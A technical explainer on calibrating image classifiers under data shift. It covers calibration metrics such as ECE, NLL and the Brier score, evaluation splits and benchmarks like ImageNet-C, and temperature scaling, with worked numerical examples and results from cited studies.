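# Temperature scaling, stochastic weight averaging and deep ensembles: calibrating image classifiers when the data shift

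## Confidence, calibration and shifted images

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, for example by identifying the species of an animal in a photograph or whether a tissue slide shows a tumour. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled images by adjusting a large set of numbers called weights. The network also gives a probability for its chosen class, and people often act on that probability, for instance by checking only the pictures where it is low. A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right. Many classifiers stop being calibrated when the pictures differ from the training images because of fog, a new camera or another hospital's scanner. Temperature scaling, stochastic weight averaging and deep ensembles are three of the simplest corrections, and none of them requires a new network design.

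### From an image to a confidence

Take an invented illustration, a network that sorts street photographs into cars, trucks and buses. A photograph enters as a grid of pixel values and passes through the network's layers, and the last layer puts out one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. Say they are 3.0 for car, 1.0 for truck and 0.0 for bus. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total:

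p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_k is the logit of class k. Here the three exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 23.8, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The predicted class is "car", and the confidence is 0.844, the probability of the predicted class.

The softmax guarantees only that its outputs are positive and sum to one, so a confidence of 0.844 need not mean that 84.4% of such predictions are correct. Doubling all three logits would leave "car" in first place but raise the confidence to 0.98. Two networks can therefore agree on the class of every photograph and still differ widely in confidence.

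Calibration supplies the missing tie. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8: if the network is calibrated, 80 of them should be right. In symbols,

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. This is a property of groups of predictions. One wrong answer at 0.8 is no evidence of bad calibration, since a calibrated network gives one wrong answer in five at that level.

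The condition also covers only the top class. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, therefore describe it as slightly weaker than full calibration, which requires the probabilities of all classes to match their frequencies. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, imagines two classifiers that give the same top probability to "no creature" for a picture but divide the rest differently between "person" and "animal". Top-class calibration treats the two outputs alike, though a self-driving car might need to respond to them differently.

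A network is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. This matters when people use confidence to decide how to handle doubtful cases. Guo and colleagues suggest that a diagnosis network should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low, and that a car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network cannot confidently predict whether the road is clear. These safeguards fail if the confidence is wrong. Gillis and Trappenberg point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) that a network that is 95% confident in the wrong class gives false assurance, and the error may go unquestioned.

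Suppose a hospital accepts a classifier's reading of a scan without a radiologist's review whenever the confidence is at least 0.9. Of 1,000 scans, 800 meet this threshold, with an average confidence of 0.95. A calibrated classifier would misread about 40 of the 800, but one that is only 85% accurate on them would misread 120. Underconfidence leads to unnecessary reviews, for example when the classifier gives a confidence of 0.85 to scans it reads correctly 97% of the time. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, consider overconfidence arguably the worse fault in practice, and in medicine it is hard to disagree.

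### Expected calibration error, worked by hand

With a finite test set nobody can check the definition directly, because few predictions share exactly the same confidence. The usual workaround is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages within each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

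Here B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, |B_m| is the number of predictions in that bin, n is the total number of predictions, acc(B_m) is the fraction of the bin's predictions that are correct, and conf(B_m) is their mean confidence. The table below applies the formula to ten invented predictions, with bins 0.2 wide. The two lowest bins are empty, so they contribute nothing.

| Bin | Confidences | Right | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Accuracy minus confidence |
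|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.52, 0.58 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.34 |

The bins hold two, three and five of the ten predictions, so

ECE = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.17 = 0.27.

This value appears as 0.27 in some papers and as 27% in others. Ten predictions are far too few for a real estimate, and the value also depends on how the analyst chooses the bins.

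ECE gives the size of the miscalibration without its direction. Seligmann and colleagues therefore remove the absolute value and keep the order accuracy minus confidence:

signed calibration error = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · (acc(B_m) − conf(B_m))

A negative result means that the network is mostly overconfident, and a positive result means that it is mostly underconfident. For the ten predictions, the result is −0.01 + 0.09 − 0.17 = −0.09. Because the sum doesn't use absolute values, it equals overall accuracy minus overall mean confidence and can be computed without bins. Seven of the ten predictions are right and the mean confidence is 0.79, which again gives 0.70 − 0.79 = −0.09.

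In this example, the signed version also understates the miscalibration, at −0.09 compared with an ECE of 0.27, because underconfidence in the middle bin offsets part of the overconfidence in the top bin. Seligmann and colleagues found that this rarely happens in their experiments. Most networks err in the same direction on nearly all predictions, so the two measures have almost the same size. They sensibly report both anyway.

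### Why a perfect ECE can be worthless

Pavlovic describes a test set of seven pictures of cats, two of dogs and one of a toad, and a classifier that labels every picture "cat" with a confidence of 0.7. Its accuracy is also 0.7, so its ECE is zero. Yet the classifier does not distinguish between the pictures, so a user who wanted to send the doubtful ones to a person could not use its confidence to pick them out.

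Two other scores catch this. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class:

NLL = −(1/n) Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i)

where x_i is an image and y_i its true class. For the street photograph above, the contribution is 0.17 if the vehicle really is a car and 2.17 if it is a truck. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, again averaged over images:

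Brier = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k (p(k | x_i) − [k = y_i])²

The bracket equals 1 when k is the true class and 0 otherwise. The photograph contributes 0.04 if the vehicle is a car and 1.50 if it is a truck. Some authors, including Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, also divide by the number of classes, so Brier scores from different papers can be compared only after checking which formula each one uses.

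In the cat example, suppose the lazy classifier reports the class frequencies, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, as its probabilities for every picture. Suppose also that a second classifier identifies all ten animals correctly, each with a confidence of 0.9, and splits the remaining 0.1 evenly between the other two classes.

| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports the class frequencies | 70% | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
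| Right every time at 0.9 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.015 |

The useless classifier has the better ECE. NLL and the Brier score rank the two classifiers correctly because both are proper scoring rules, meaning that their expected value is best when the predicted probabilities are the true probabilities of the classes given the image. Ovadia and colleagues break the Brier score into uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability, which explains the result. Uncertainty depends only on how mixed the labels are. Resolution measures how far the predictions for single images depart from the overall class frequencies, and reliability is the calibration error. The useless classifier has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty of the labels, 0.46.

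Neither score replaces ECE, however, because both mix accuracy with calibration. A more accurate network can have a lower Brier score than another network and still be more overconfident. NLL grows without limit as the probability assigned to the true class approaches zero (it is 4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and 9.2 at 0.0001), so a few such predictions can dominate the average. The Brier score, in the form given here, cannot exceed 2 per image, and Ovadia and colleagues note that it responds weakly to the probabilities of rare events.

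### Corruption, natural shift and unknown classes

All these measures can be computed on any set of test images. Clean data are test images from the same distribution as the training images, and good results on them don't guarantee good results on other images. Shifted data show the same classes under different conditions. Accuracy usually falls on shifted data, but a network can lose accuracy and stay calibrated. If a network is right 95% of the time on clean street scenes and 60% of the time in fog, it remains calibrated as long as its confidence in fog drops to match. If its mean confidence in fog is 0.85, the signed calibration error is −0.25, and anyone relying on the confidence can't tell how far accuracy has fallen.

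Artificial corruption is the easiest kind of shift to study. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C by using algorithms to corrupt the validation images of ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Each type imitates something that happens to real pictures, such as Gaussian noise in low light, motion blur when the camera moves quickly, frost on the lens, or blocky artefacts from file compression. Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of each image. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour images in ten classes. The benchmark also has one extra type per group, which some papers include. Ovadia and colleagues tested 16 types,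 while Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, used all 19.

These sets are useful because researchers can control the damage to the images. Each damaged image keeps its known label and has a clean version, and the severity is adjustable, so a researcher can plot ECE against severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the images for testing only and discouraged training on the corruptions. In earlier experiments that they cite, further training on one type of blur was not enough to make a network robust to other blurs.

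*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with natural shift, in which the training and test examples differ for reasons that arise in real use. In Camelyon17, a network is trained to find tumours on tissue slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from a different one. In iWildCam, it is trained to identify animal species in photographs from one set of motion-triggered cameras and tested on photographs from cameras at other places. Macro F1, a score that weighs missed and false identifications and counts every species equally, fell from 47.0 on new photographs from the training cameras to 31.0 on photographs from new cameras. Shift can also occur when the training data include all the test conditions but in different proportions. A land-use classifier trained on satellite images from both the Americas and Africa was right on 55.3% of test images from the Americas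 and 32.8% of those from Africa.

Real shifts usually involve several changes at once. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compiled chest X-ray data from two collections, and in these data the scanner, the patient population and the share of diseased patients all change together. This is one reason to be careful with conclusions drawn from corrupted images alone, and Roschewitz and colleagues observe that most work on calibration under shift has relied on such images. Koh and colleagues cite a method that made networks more robust on a standard image set but consistently less robust on satellite pictures.

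Unknown-class images belong to none of the classes that the network learned. Ovadia and colleagues gave photographs of house numbers to networks trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. Every possible answer is then wrong, and with no true label to compare with the prediction, calibration in the ordinary sense is undefined. One can still check whether the confidence drops, so they plotted the distributions of the confidence and of the entropy, which is higher the more evenly the probability is spread over the classes. A method may do well on this test and badly on corrupted images, or the reverse, so the two kinds of result need to be interpreted separately.

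### The overconfidence finding of 2017

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana showed that the neural networks of their day typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two classes. Guo and colleagues tested the much deeper networks of 2017 and found them poorly calibrated. Their best-known comparison uses CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet, one of the leading designs of the time, was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The ECE was 4.85% for LeNet and 16.53% for the ResNet.

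That pair is an extreme case. On CIFAR-10 the same two designs had ECEs of 3.02% and 4.6%, and on ImageNet two large networks had ECEs of 5.48% and 6.28%. Guo and colleagues put the typical range at 4 to 10%. The exception was the house-number image set, on which a network with an error rate of 1.98% had an ECE of 0.44%.

They also varied the network's design and training one factor at a time. ECE rose as they made a ResNet deeper or wider. It also rose when they added batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network during training, and when they weakened weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not claim that these choices cause miscalibration, but they suggested a mechanism. Training minimises NLL on the training images. Once the network classifies nearly all of those correctly, it can lower the NLL further only by raising its confidence, and a large network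 has the capacity to keep doing so. Late in the training of one 110-layer network, the test NLL got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%, so choosing the network with the best accuracy would mean choosing an overconfident one.

All of these measurements were made on clean data. Two years later, Ovadia and colleagues tested calibration on corrupted images and found that both calibration and accuracy worsened as the corruption increased, for every method they tried.

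The 2017 finding does not hold for all newer designs. Minderer and colleagues found that several accurate model families from around 2021 were well calibrated, and Hekler and colleagues found that more recent ones were underconfident on clean ImageNet images. Networks can still be overconfident under shift, though. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of networks for satellite imagery, the ECE of one pretrained network reached 0.400 under simulated cloud of medium severity.

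### Three points at which to intervene

Temperature scaling divides all of a trained classifier's logits by one number, the temperature T, chosen on held-out validation images. This changes the classifier's confidence but not its predicted classes, because the order of the logits stays the same.

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) takes the weights a network passes through late in training and averages them into a single network. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) proposed it to improve accuracy in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*.

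A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks, each trained independently from a different random start (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*). An ensemble typically has five to ten networks, called members, and each one requires a full training run and an additional pass for every image.

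## Setting up a fair test

Each of the three methods has settings to choose, such as the temperature, the epoch at which weight averaging starts or the number of ensemble members. Using the test images to choose them is, in a small way, training on those images. So the first step is to divide the data before training anything.

### Four sets of images

The training set determines the weights. The validation set, which the network never trains on, determines the temperature and all other choices, including the learning rate and the checkpoint (a state of the network saved during training). The clean and shifted test sets are for measurement only.

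Training images cannot serve as validation images. A large network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, so a temperature fitted to them would leave its confidence too high on new images. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) split 50,000 labelled, held-out ImageNet images into three sets: 20,000 to fit a correction similar to temperature scaling, 5,000 to place the bins and 25,000 to measure the calibration error.

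CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come with only a training set and a test set. Holding out training images for validation makes the network hard to compare with published ones trained on the full set. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits the test set at random into two halves, fits the temperature on each half and evaluates on the other. It averages the results over five such splits, a procedure it calls test-time cross-validation.

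Information can leak between the fitting and test sets in two ways that are easy to miss. ImageNet-C reuses the ImageNet validation images, so anyone who fits a temperature on half of them should test only on corrupted copies of the other half. Several scans of one patient, or a burst of frames from one camera, should also stay together in the same set.

### When shifted test images influence a choice

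Suppose the earlier network, which is right 95% of the time on clean street scenes and 60% of the time in fog, has only two classes and always reports a confidence of 0.95 on clean images and 0.85 in fog. If someone fits the temperature on the labelled foggy test images, the NLL is lowest at T = 4.3, where the confidence equals the accuracy. The foggy ECE falls from 0.25 to zero, but only because the same labels were used to fit the temperature and compute the score. Someone running the network in real fog would not have the labels needed to find this temperature. On clean images, the same temperature lowers the confidence to 0.67, although the network is still right 95% of the time.

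Picking a checkpoint on shifted test images does the same damage but is harder to notice. Suppose twenty equally good networks have measured ECEs that differ only by independent chance errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest of the twenty will on average be almost 0.02 below the mean, so a researcher who reports that one will be reporting an improvement that is due to chance.

Kumar and colleagues point out that recalibration needs few images, so a hospital with a small labelled sample from its new scanner can recalibrate its classifier on them. The final test is fair if it uses different images, but it measures adaptation to a known shift, which is easier than staying calibrated under an unknown one. Developers who want to use shifted images to guide their choices can reserve whole corruption types for this and test on the others.

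### How ECE estimates go wrong

Even with clean splits, an estimated ECE can be too low or too high. It is too low when overconfident and underconfident predictions share a bin. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry et al., 2019) gives an extreme example with 450 predictions at a confidence of 0.52, all wrong, and 550 at 0.58, all right. With ten bins of equal width, all 1,000 fall between 0.5 and 0.6, where the accuracy is 0.55 and the mean confidence is 0.553, so the ECE is 0.003. Bins narrow enough to separate the two groups would give an ECE of 0.45 × 0.52 + 0.55 × 0.42 = 0.465.

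Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can only hide calibration error and never add any. For a recalibrated ImageNet network, the usual 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the real figure was at least twice that. (They averaged squared gaps and took the root, but found the same pattern with ordinary ECE.)

More bins also mean fewer images in each, which raises the ECE estimate. Suppose a bin holds 20 images, all with a confidence of 0.8, and the network is perfectly calibrated. On average, it classifies 16 correctly. By chance it may get 15 or 17 right, a gap of 0.05, or 14 or 18, a gap of 0.10. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so bins with too many correct predictions don't cancel those with too few. Over many such draws, the average gap is 0.07. With 2,000 images in the bin, it is 0.007. The signed calibration error doesn't have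 this upward bias because chance deviations in opposite directions offset each other.

Many test sets have too few images to measure calibration error reliably. In simulations by Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, 2020), detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 images, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. ECE is also biased upward on small samples, which distorts comparisons between test sets of different sizes. If the clean set has 10,000 images and the shifted set has 500, ECE will tend to be higher on the shifted set even if calibration is unchanged. Measuring the clean ECE on random subsets of 500 images removes most of that effect.

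A correction from weather forecasting subtracts the gap that chance alone would produce. Kumar and colleagues analysed it for squared gaps:

debiased squared error = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · [(acc(B_m) − conf(B_m))² − acc(B_m)(1 − acc(B_m)) / (|B_m| − 1)]

The number of images the corrected estimate needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, whereas the uncorrected estimate needs a number proportional to the number of bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the corrected estimate can be slightly negative for a well-calibrated network. A negative value looks odd in a table but is harmless.

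Confident networks put most images into the top one or two equal-width bins and leave the rest nearly empty. Bins with equal numbers of images avoid this, and Roelofs and colleagues found them less biased for every binned estimator they tried. They also give rankings that depend less on the number of bins. When Nixon and colleagues ranked recalibration methods with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.59 with equal-count bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias vanishes only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of images, and cites a proposal to use a number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of images. If the constant of proportionality is 1, that gives about 22 bins for 10,000 images and 8 for 500.

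Some measures related to ECE take a plain average over bins instead of a weighted one. The two averages agree when the bins have equal counts but can differ greatly when they have equal widths. For example, if one bin has 990 images and a gap of 0.01, and another has ten images and a gap of 0.30, the weighted average is 0.013 and the unweighted one is 0.155. The adaptive calibration error of Nixon and colleagues uses equal-count bins and a plain average, but it also covers the probabilities of all classes, so its values are not comparable with an ECE.

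Newer estimators are designed to avoid hand-chosen bins. Roelofs and colleagues increase the number of equal-count bins as long as accuracy does not fall from one bin to the next. They compared their estimator with ordinary ECE on choosing the best of three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers, taking a fitted calibration curve as the truth. Their estimator gave the right answer for seven classifiers, and ordinary ECE did so for three.

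*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error without bins. The method fits a recalibration function on four fifths of the test predictions, measures how much the function improves the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been held out once. A poor fit can only lower the estimate on average, so the method gives a lower bound. The paper tests it on artificial labels with a known calibration error, built from classifier outputs in *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods. With two classes, most estimators that fit and measure on the same predictions overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for versions of the new method. With more classes, the new method typically recovered only about 70% of the true error. All of these classifiers used tabular data, so the method's accuracy on image classifiers is still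 unknown.

ECE changes when accuracy changes, whichever estimator is used. Suppose a network is 70% accurate with a mean confidence of 0.80 and is overconfident in every bin, so that its ECE is 0.10. A change in training raises its accuracy to 74% and leaves every confidence as it was. If the network is still overconfident in every bin, its ECE is now 0.06. Users benefit, but the improvement comes from higher accuracy, not lower confidence. For an underconfident network, the same gain in accuracy would have raised the ECE. Reporting accuracy and mean confidence side by side shows which of the two changed.

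### Each method at its own best temperature

Training leaves every network with an implicit temperature, and nothing guarantees that it is a good one. Ashukha and colleagues argue that comparing methods as they come out of training can therefore produce an almost arbitrary ranking, since one method may lose only because of a fault that a single fitted number would repair. Their remedy is to fit a temperature for each method first and compare afterwards. The resulting score is the calibrated log-likelihood:

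CLL = (1/n) Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i; T*)

where T* is the temperature that gives the method its lowest NLL on validation images. CLL is minus the NLL at that temperature, so higher is better.

Applying temperature scaling before comparing methods changed the results. In one experiment, each member of an ImageNet ensemble received a different random crop of the image. Without scaling, the crops improved accuracy but worsened the log-likelihood. After scaling, the crops helped, and the negative log-likelihood of a 50-network ensemble fell from 0.788 to 0.739. On CIFAR-10, once each method had its own temperature, a single ordinary network matched several more elaborate methods on three of four network designs.

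However, CLL reflects accuracy as well as calibration. Its correlation with accuracy was above 0.95, so a ranking by CLL is close to a ranking by accuracy.

Since a CLL value means little by itself, Ashukha and colleagues converted it into a number of networks. The deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) of a method that averages k networks is the size of the smallest deep ensemble with at least the same CLL:

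DEE(k) = min { l ≥ 1 : CLL of a deep ensemble of l members ≥ CLL of the method with k networks }

They interpolated between whole numbers, so a DEE of 2.5 is possible. They trained 1,024 networks on the two CIFAR datasets to have enough independent ones for the comparison. The ranges below cover different network designs and both datasets.

| Method | How it obtains its networks | DEE of 100 networks, CIFAR | DEE of 50 networks, ImageNet |
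|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensembles | Saves one at the end of each long learning-rate cycle | 6.2 to 100 | 4.2 |
| Fast geometric ensembling | Saves one per short cycle after ordinary training | 2.9 to 9.5 | 1.5 |
| SWAG | Samples from a Gaussian fitted to late weights | 2.0 to 6.0 | not tested |
| Dropout | Switches off random parts of one network | 1.1 to 1.5 | not tested |

A hundred networks sampled with SWAG performed as well as two to six independently trained ones. Ten samples were already equivalent to 1.5 to 4.2, so the other ninety added little. Ashukha and colleagues attribute the advantage of independent training to its runs ending in different solutions, while SWAG and dropout stay near one. They did not include plain SWA, so the table provides no evidence about it.

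### Does the rule carry over to shifted images?

All of these results are for clean data, and the reasoning only partly applies to shifted images. It still makes sense to correct each method's implicit temperature before comparing, but the temperature has to be fitted on clean validation images. A user facing an unexpected shift has no others, so the test then measures what that user would get.

A temperature fitted on clean images may not be the best one for shifted images, and for some methods it may be harmful. A method that is underconfident on clean images gets a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence everywhere, including on shifted images where it may already be too confident. Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under shift often comes with worse calibration on clean data, so tuning for one can worsen the other. It is safest to report every method twice,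 at T = 1 and at its clean-data temperature. A temperature fitted on labelled shifted images can appear as a third result, marked as a limit users could not reach without those labels.

### Equal budgets

Comparing a ten-member ensemble with one ordinary network shows the benefit of using ten times as much storage and computation for training and prediction, but not whether using those resources differently would help more. One obvious alternative is a single larger network. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* argues that such a network can match an ensemble's uncertainty estimates and robustness to shift.

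A method that takes less computation to train can take more to make predictions. On CIFAR, Ashukha and colleagues found that methods which save several networks from one training run matched deep ensembles with two to five times fewer training epochs, but needed many more networks to do so, which increased the computation for prediction by up to 25 times. These methods would suit a laboratory that trains often and classifies few images, but not a company that classifies millions of images a day. A fair table therefore reports the computation for both training and prediction for every method. It should also include the computation used to search for good settings, since giving one method fifty trial runs and its rival none would favor the first.

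### What to report

For each method, on the clean test set and on every shifted one:

- accuracy
- NLL or Brier score, with the formula for the latter
- ECE, with the number and type of bins and the number of test images
- signed calibration error
- the type of shift and, for corruptions, results at each severity as well as the average
- the temperature, and which images it was fitted on
- the number of independent training runs, with the spread between them
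- training cost, and passes per image at prediction

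## Fitting a temperature after training

Temperature scaling starts from a network that has finished training and leaves its weights alone. It takes three steps:

1. Run the network on the validation images and save the logits and the true labels.
2. Find the temperature T that gives the lowest NLL on those images.
3. Divide the logits of every later image by T before applying the softmax.

In symbols, the new probability of class k is

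p_T(k | x) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

and the fitted temperature is the T > 0 that minimises

−(1/n) Σ_i log p_T(y_i | x_i)

over the n validation images. The original network corresponds to T = 1. A higher temperature shrinks the gaps between the logits and lowers the confidence, and a lower one raises it. The table shows this for an image with logits 4, 1 and 0. Its last column multiplies each original logit by its class's probability and adds the results.

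| T | Scaled logits | Probabilities | Probability-weighted logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 2, 0 | 0.997, 0.002, 0.000 | 3.99 |
| 1 | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 3.79 |
| 1.5 | 2.67, 0.67, 0 | 0.83, 0.11, 0.06 | 3.43 |
| 2 | 2, 0.5, 0 | 0.74, 0.16, 0.10 | 3.11 |

Temperature scaling also works when a system returns only probabilities. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total gives exactly the same result as dividing the logits by T, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*.

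### Why there is one best temperature

The calculation is simpler with the inverse temperature b = 1/T, which multiplies the logits. The NLL becomes

L(b) = (1/n) Σ_i [log Σ_k exp(b z_ik) − b z_i,y_i]

where z_ik is the logit of class k for image i and z_i,y_i is the logit of that image's true class. Differentiating once and then again gives

L′(b) = (1/n) Σ_i [Σ_k p_b(k | x_i) z_ik − z_i,y_i]

L″(b) = (1/n) Σ_i Var_i(z)

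where Var_i(z) is the variance of image i's logits when each class has weight p_b(k | x_i). A variance is never negative, so the NLL is a convex, bowl-shaped function of b. Wherever the slope is zero, the NLL is at its minimum, and there

(1/n) Σ_i Σ_k p_b(k | x_i) z_ik = (1/n) Σ_i z_i,y_i.

At the best temperature, the average probability-weighted logit equals the average logit of the true class. Guo and colleagues showed that temperature scaling gives the probabilities with the highest total entropy among all those that satisfy this condition.

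Suppose a validation set has ten images, each with logits 4, 1 and 0. The class with the highest logit is correct for eight images, the second-highest for one and the lowest for one. The average true-class logit is (8 × 4 + 1 + 0)/10 = 3.3. According to the table, the weighted logit is 3.43 at T = 1.5 and 3.11 at T = 2, so the best temperature is between them, at 1.69. The confidence at that temperature is 0.79, just under the accuracy of 0.80, because the condition matches logits and not accuracy. In 2023, Clarté and colleagues proposed matching the mean confidence to the accuracy instead, which here gives T = 1.65. Mattei and Loureiro describe the two approaches as competitive.

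Since the slope only rises as b increases, a program can find its zero by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) compared bisection with four existing implementations and found that bisection was faster and gave an equal or lower test loss. Most existing code searches over T, and the NLL is not convex in T. Poor step sizes sometimes stop the search before it reaches the best value.

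The NLL has no minimum if the network classifies every validation image correctly. Lowering T then always lowers the NLL, so the fit drives T towards zero and every confidence towards 1. This can happen with a small validation set. A network that is 99% accurate makes no errors on 250 random images about 8% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro suggest not allowing T below 1, though that would also prevent the fit from correcting an underconfident network. Berta and colleagues instead use light smoothing to keep T above zero.

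### What scaling leaves unchanged

Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted classes, so accuracy stays the same on both clean and shifted data. Mattei and Loureiro proved that a linear correction of the logits, which multiplies them by a matrix and adds constants, keeps every prediction only if it is equivalent to temperature scaling.

However, temperature scaling can change the ranking of images by confidence if there are three or more classes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with two images, one with logits −2, −3 and −3 and the other with 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512. At T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the order reverses. The higher temperature moves probability to both of the first image's other classes, whereas in the second image one other class already had nearly half. With two classes,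 the confidence depends only on the gap between the logits, so the order never changes.

According to the paper, such reversals should matter for very few images. A hospital that always reviews the 100 scans with the lowest confidence will therefore pick nearly the same ones after temperature scaling, although a hospital that reviews every scan with a confidence below 0.9 may review many more.

### The 2017 results

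Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 15 image classifiers, all convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the picture. The table gives the ECE of eight of them as a percentage, computed with 15 bins. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and added constant. Matrix scaling also lets each new logit depend on all the old ones.

| Images (classes) | Network | Validation images | Before | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
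|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200) | ResNet-50 | 2,897 | 9.19 | 1.85 | 3.00 | 21.13 |
| Cars (196) | ResNet-50 | 4,020 | 4.30 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 10.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 5,000 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 5,000 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 5,000 | 4.85 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 13.24 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 25,000 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | did not converge |
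| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 25,000 | 6.28 | 1.99 | 2.24 | did not converge |
| House numbers (10) | ResNet-152 | 6,000 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 improved the most. Its NLL also fell, from 1.50 to 1.04, while its error rate stayed at 27.83%.

Matrix scaling failed on CIFAR-100 because it had to fit 10,100 parameters for the 100 classes, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 validation images. It raised the ResNet's error rate to 38.77%. Vector scaling didn't have this problem, but the multipliers it learned were nearly equal, so it ended up close to temperature scaling. Its ECE was higher than temperature scaling's on 13 of the 15 networks, though by less than 0.4 points on all but the bird classifier. A single temperature was enough to correct most of the miscalibration in these networks.

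A few other methods had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in some cases. Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured in its bin, had an ECE of 1.74% on the cars. But it can change the predicted class, and on ImageNet it raised the ResNet's error rate from 22.31% to 48.1%.

A temperature has less to correct in the newer networks that Minderer and colleagues found to be well calibrated, notably those without convolutions. Matrix scaling has also improved. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) fit a temperature first and then adjust it for each class and each pair of classes, with a stronger penalty on these adjustments when validation images are few. They report substantial gains over the older versions of temperature, vector and matrix scaling. Their method is worth trying on clean data when there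 are many validation images per class, as long as one checks that accuracy has not dropped.

### How many validation images

The curvature of the NLL shows how precisely a validation set determines the temperature. If the scaled probabilities are about right, the standard error of b is roughly

1 / √(n × average variance of the logits).

For images like the ten in the example, the standard error of T is about 0.13 with 250 validation images and 0.03 with 5,000. An error of that size changes the confidence by about 0.025 with 250 images and 0.006 with 5,000.

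In *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026), the expected calibration error (ECE) of a CIFAR-10 classifier after temperature scaling was 0.0106 with 5,000 validation images and 0.0244 with 250. Two corrections that each have one more parameter than temperature scaling deteriorated faster, reaching an ECE of about 0.035 with 250 images. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) found that a tenth of the usual validation set was enough for a low ECE on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

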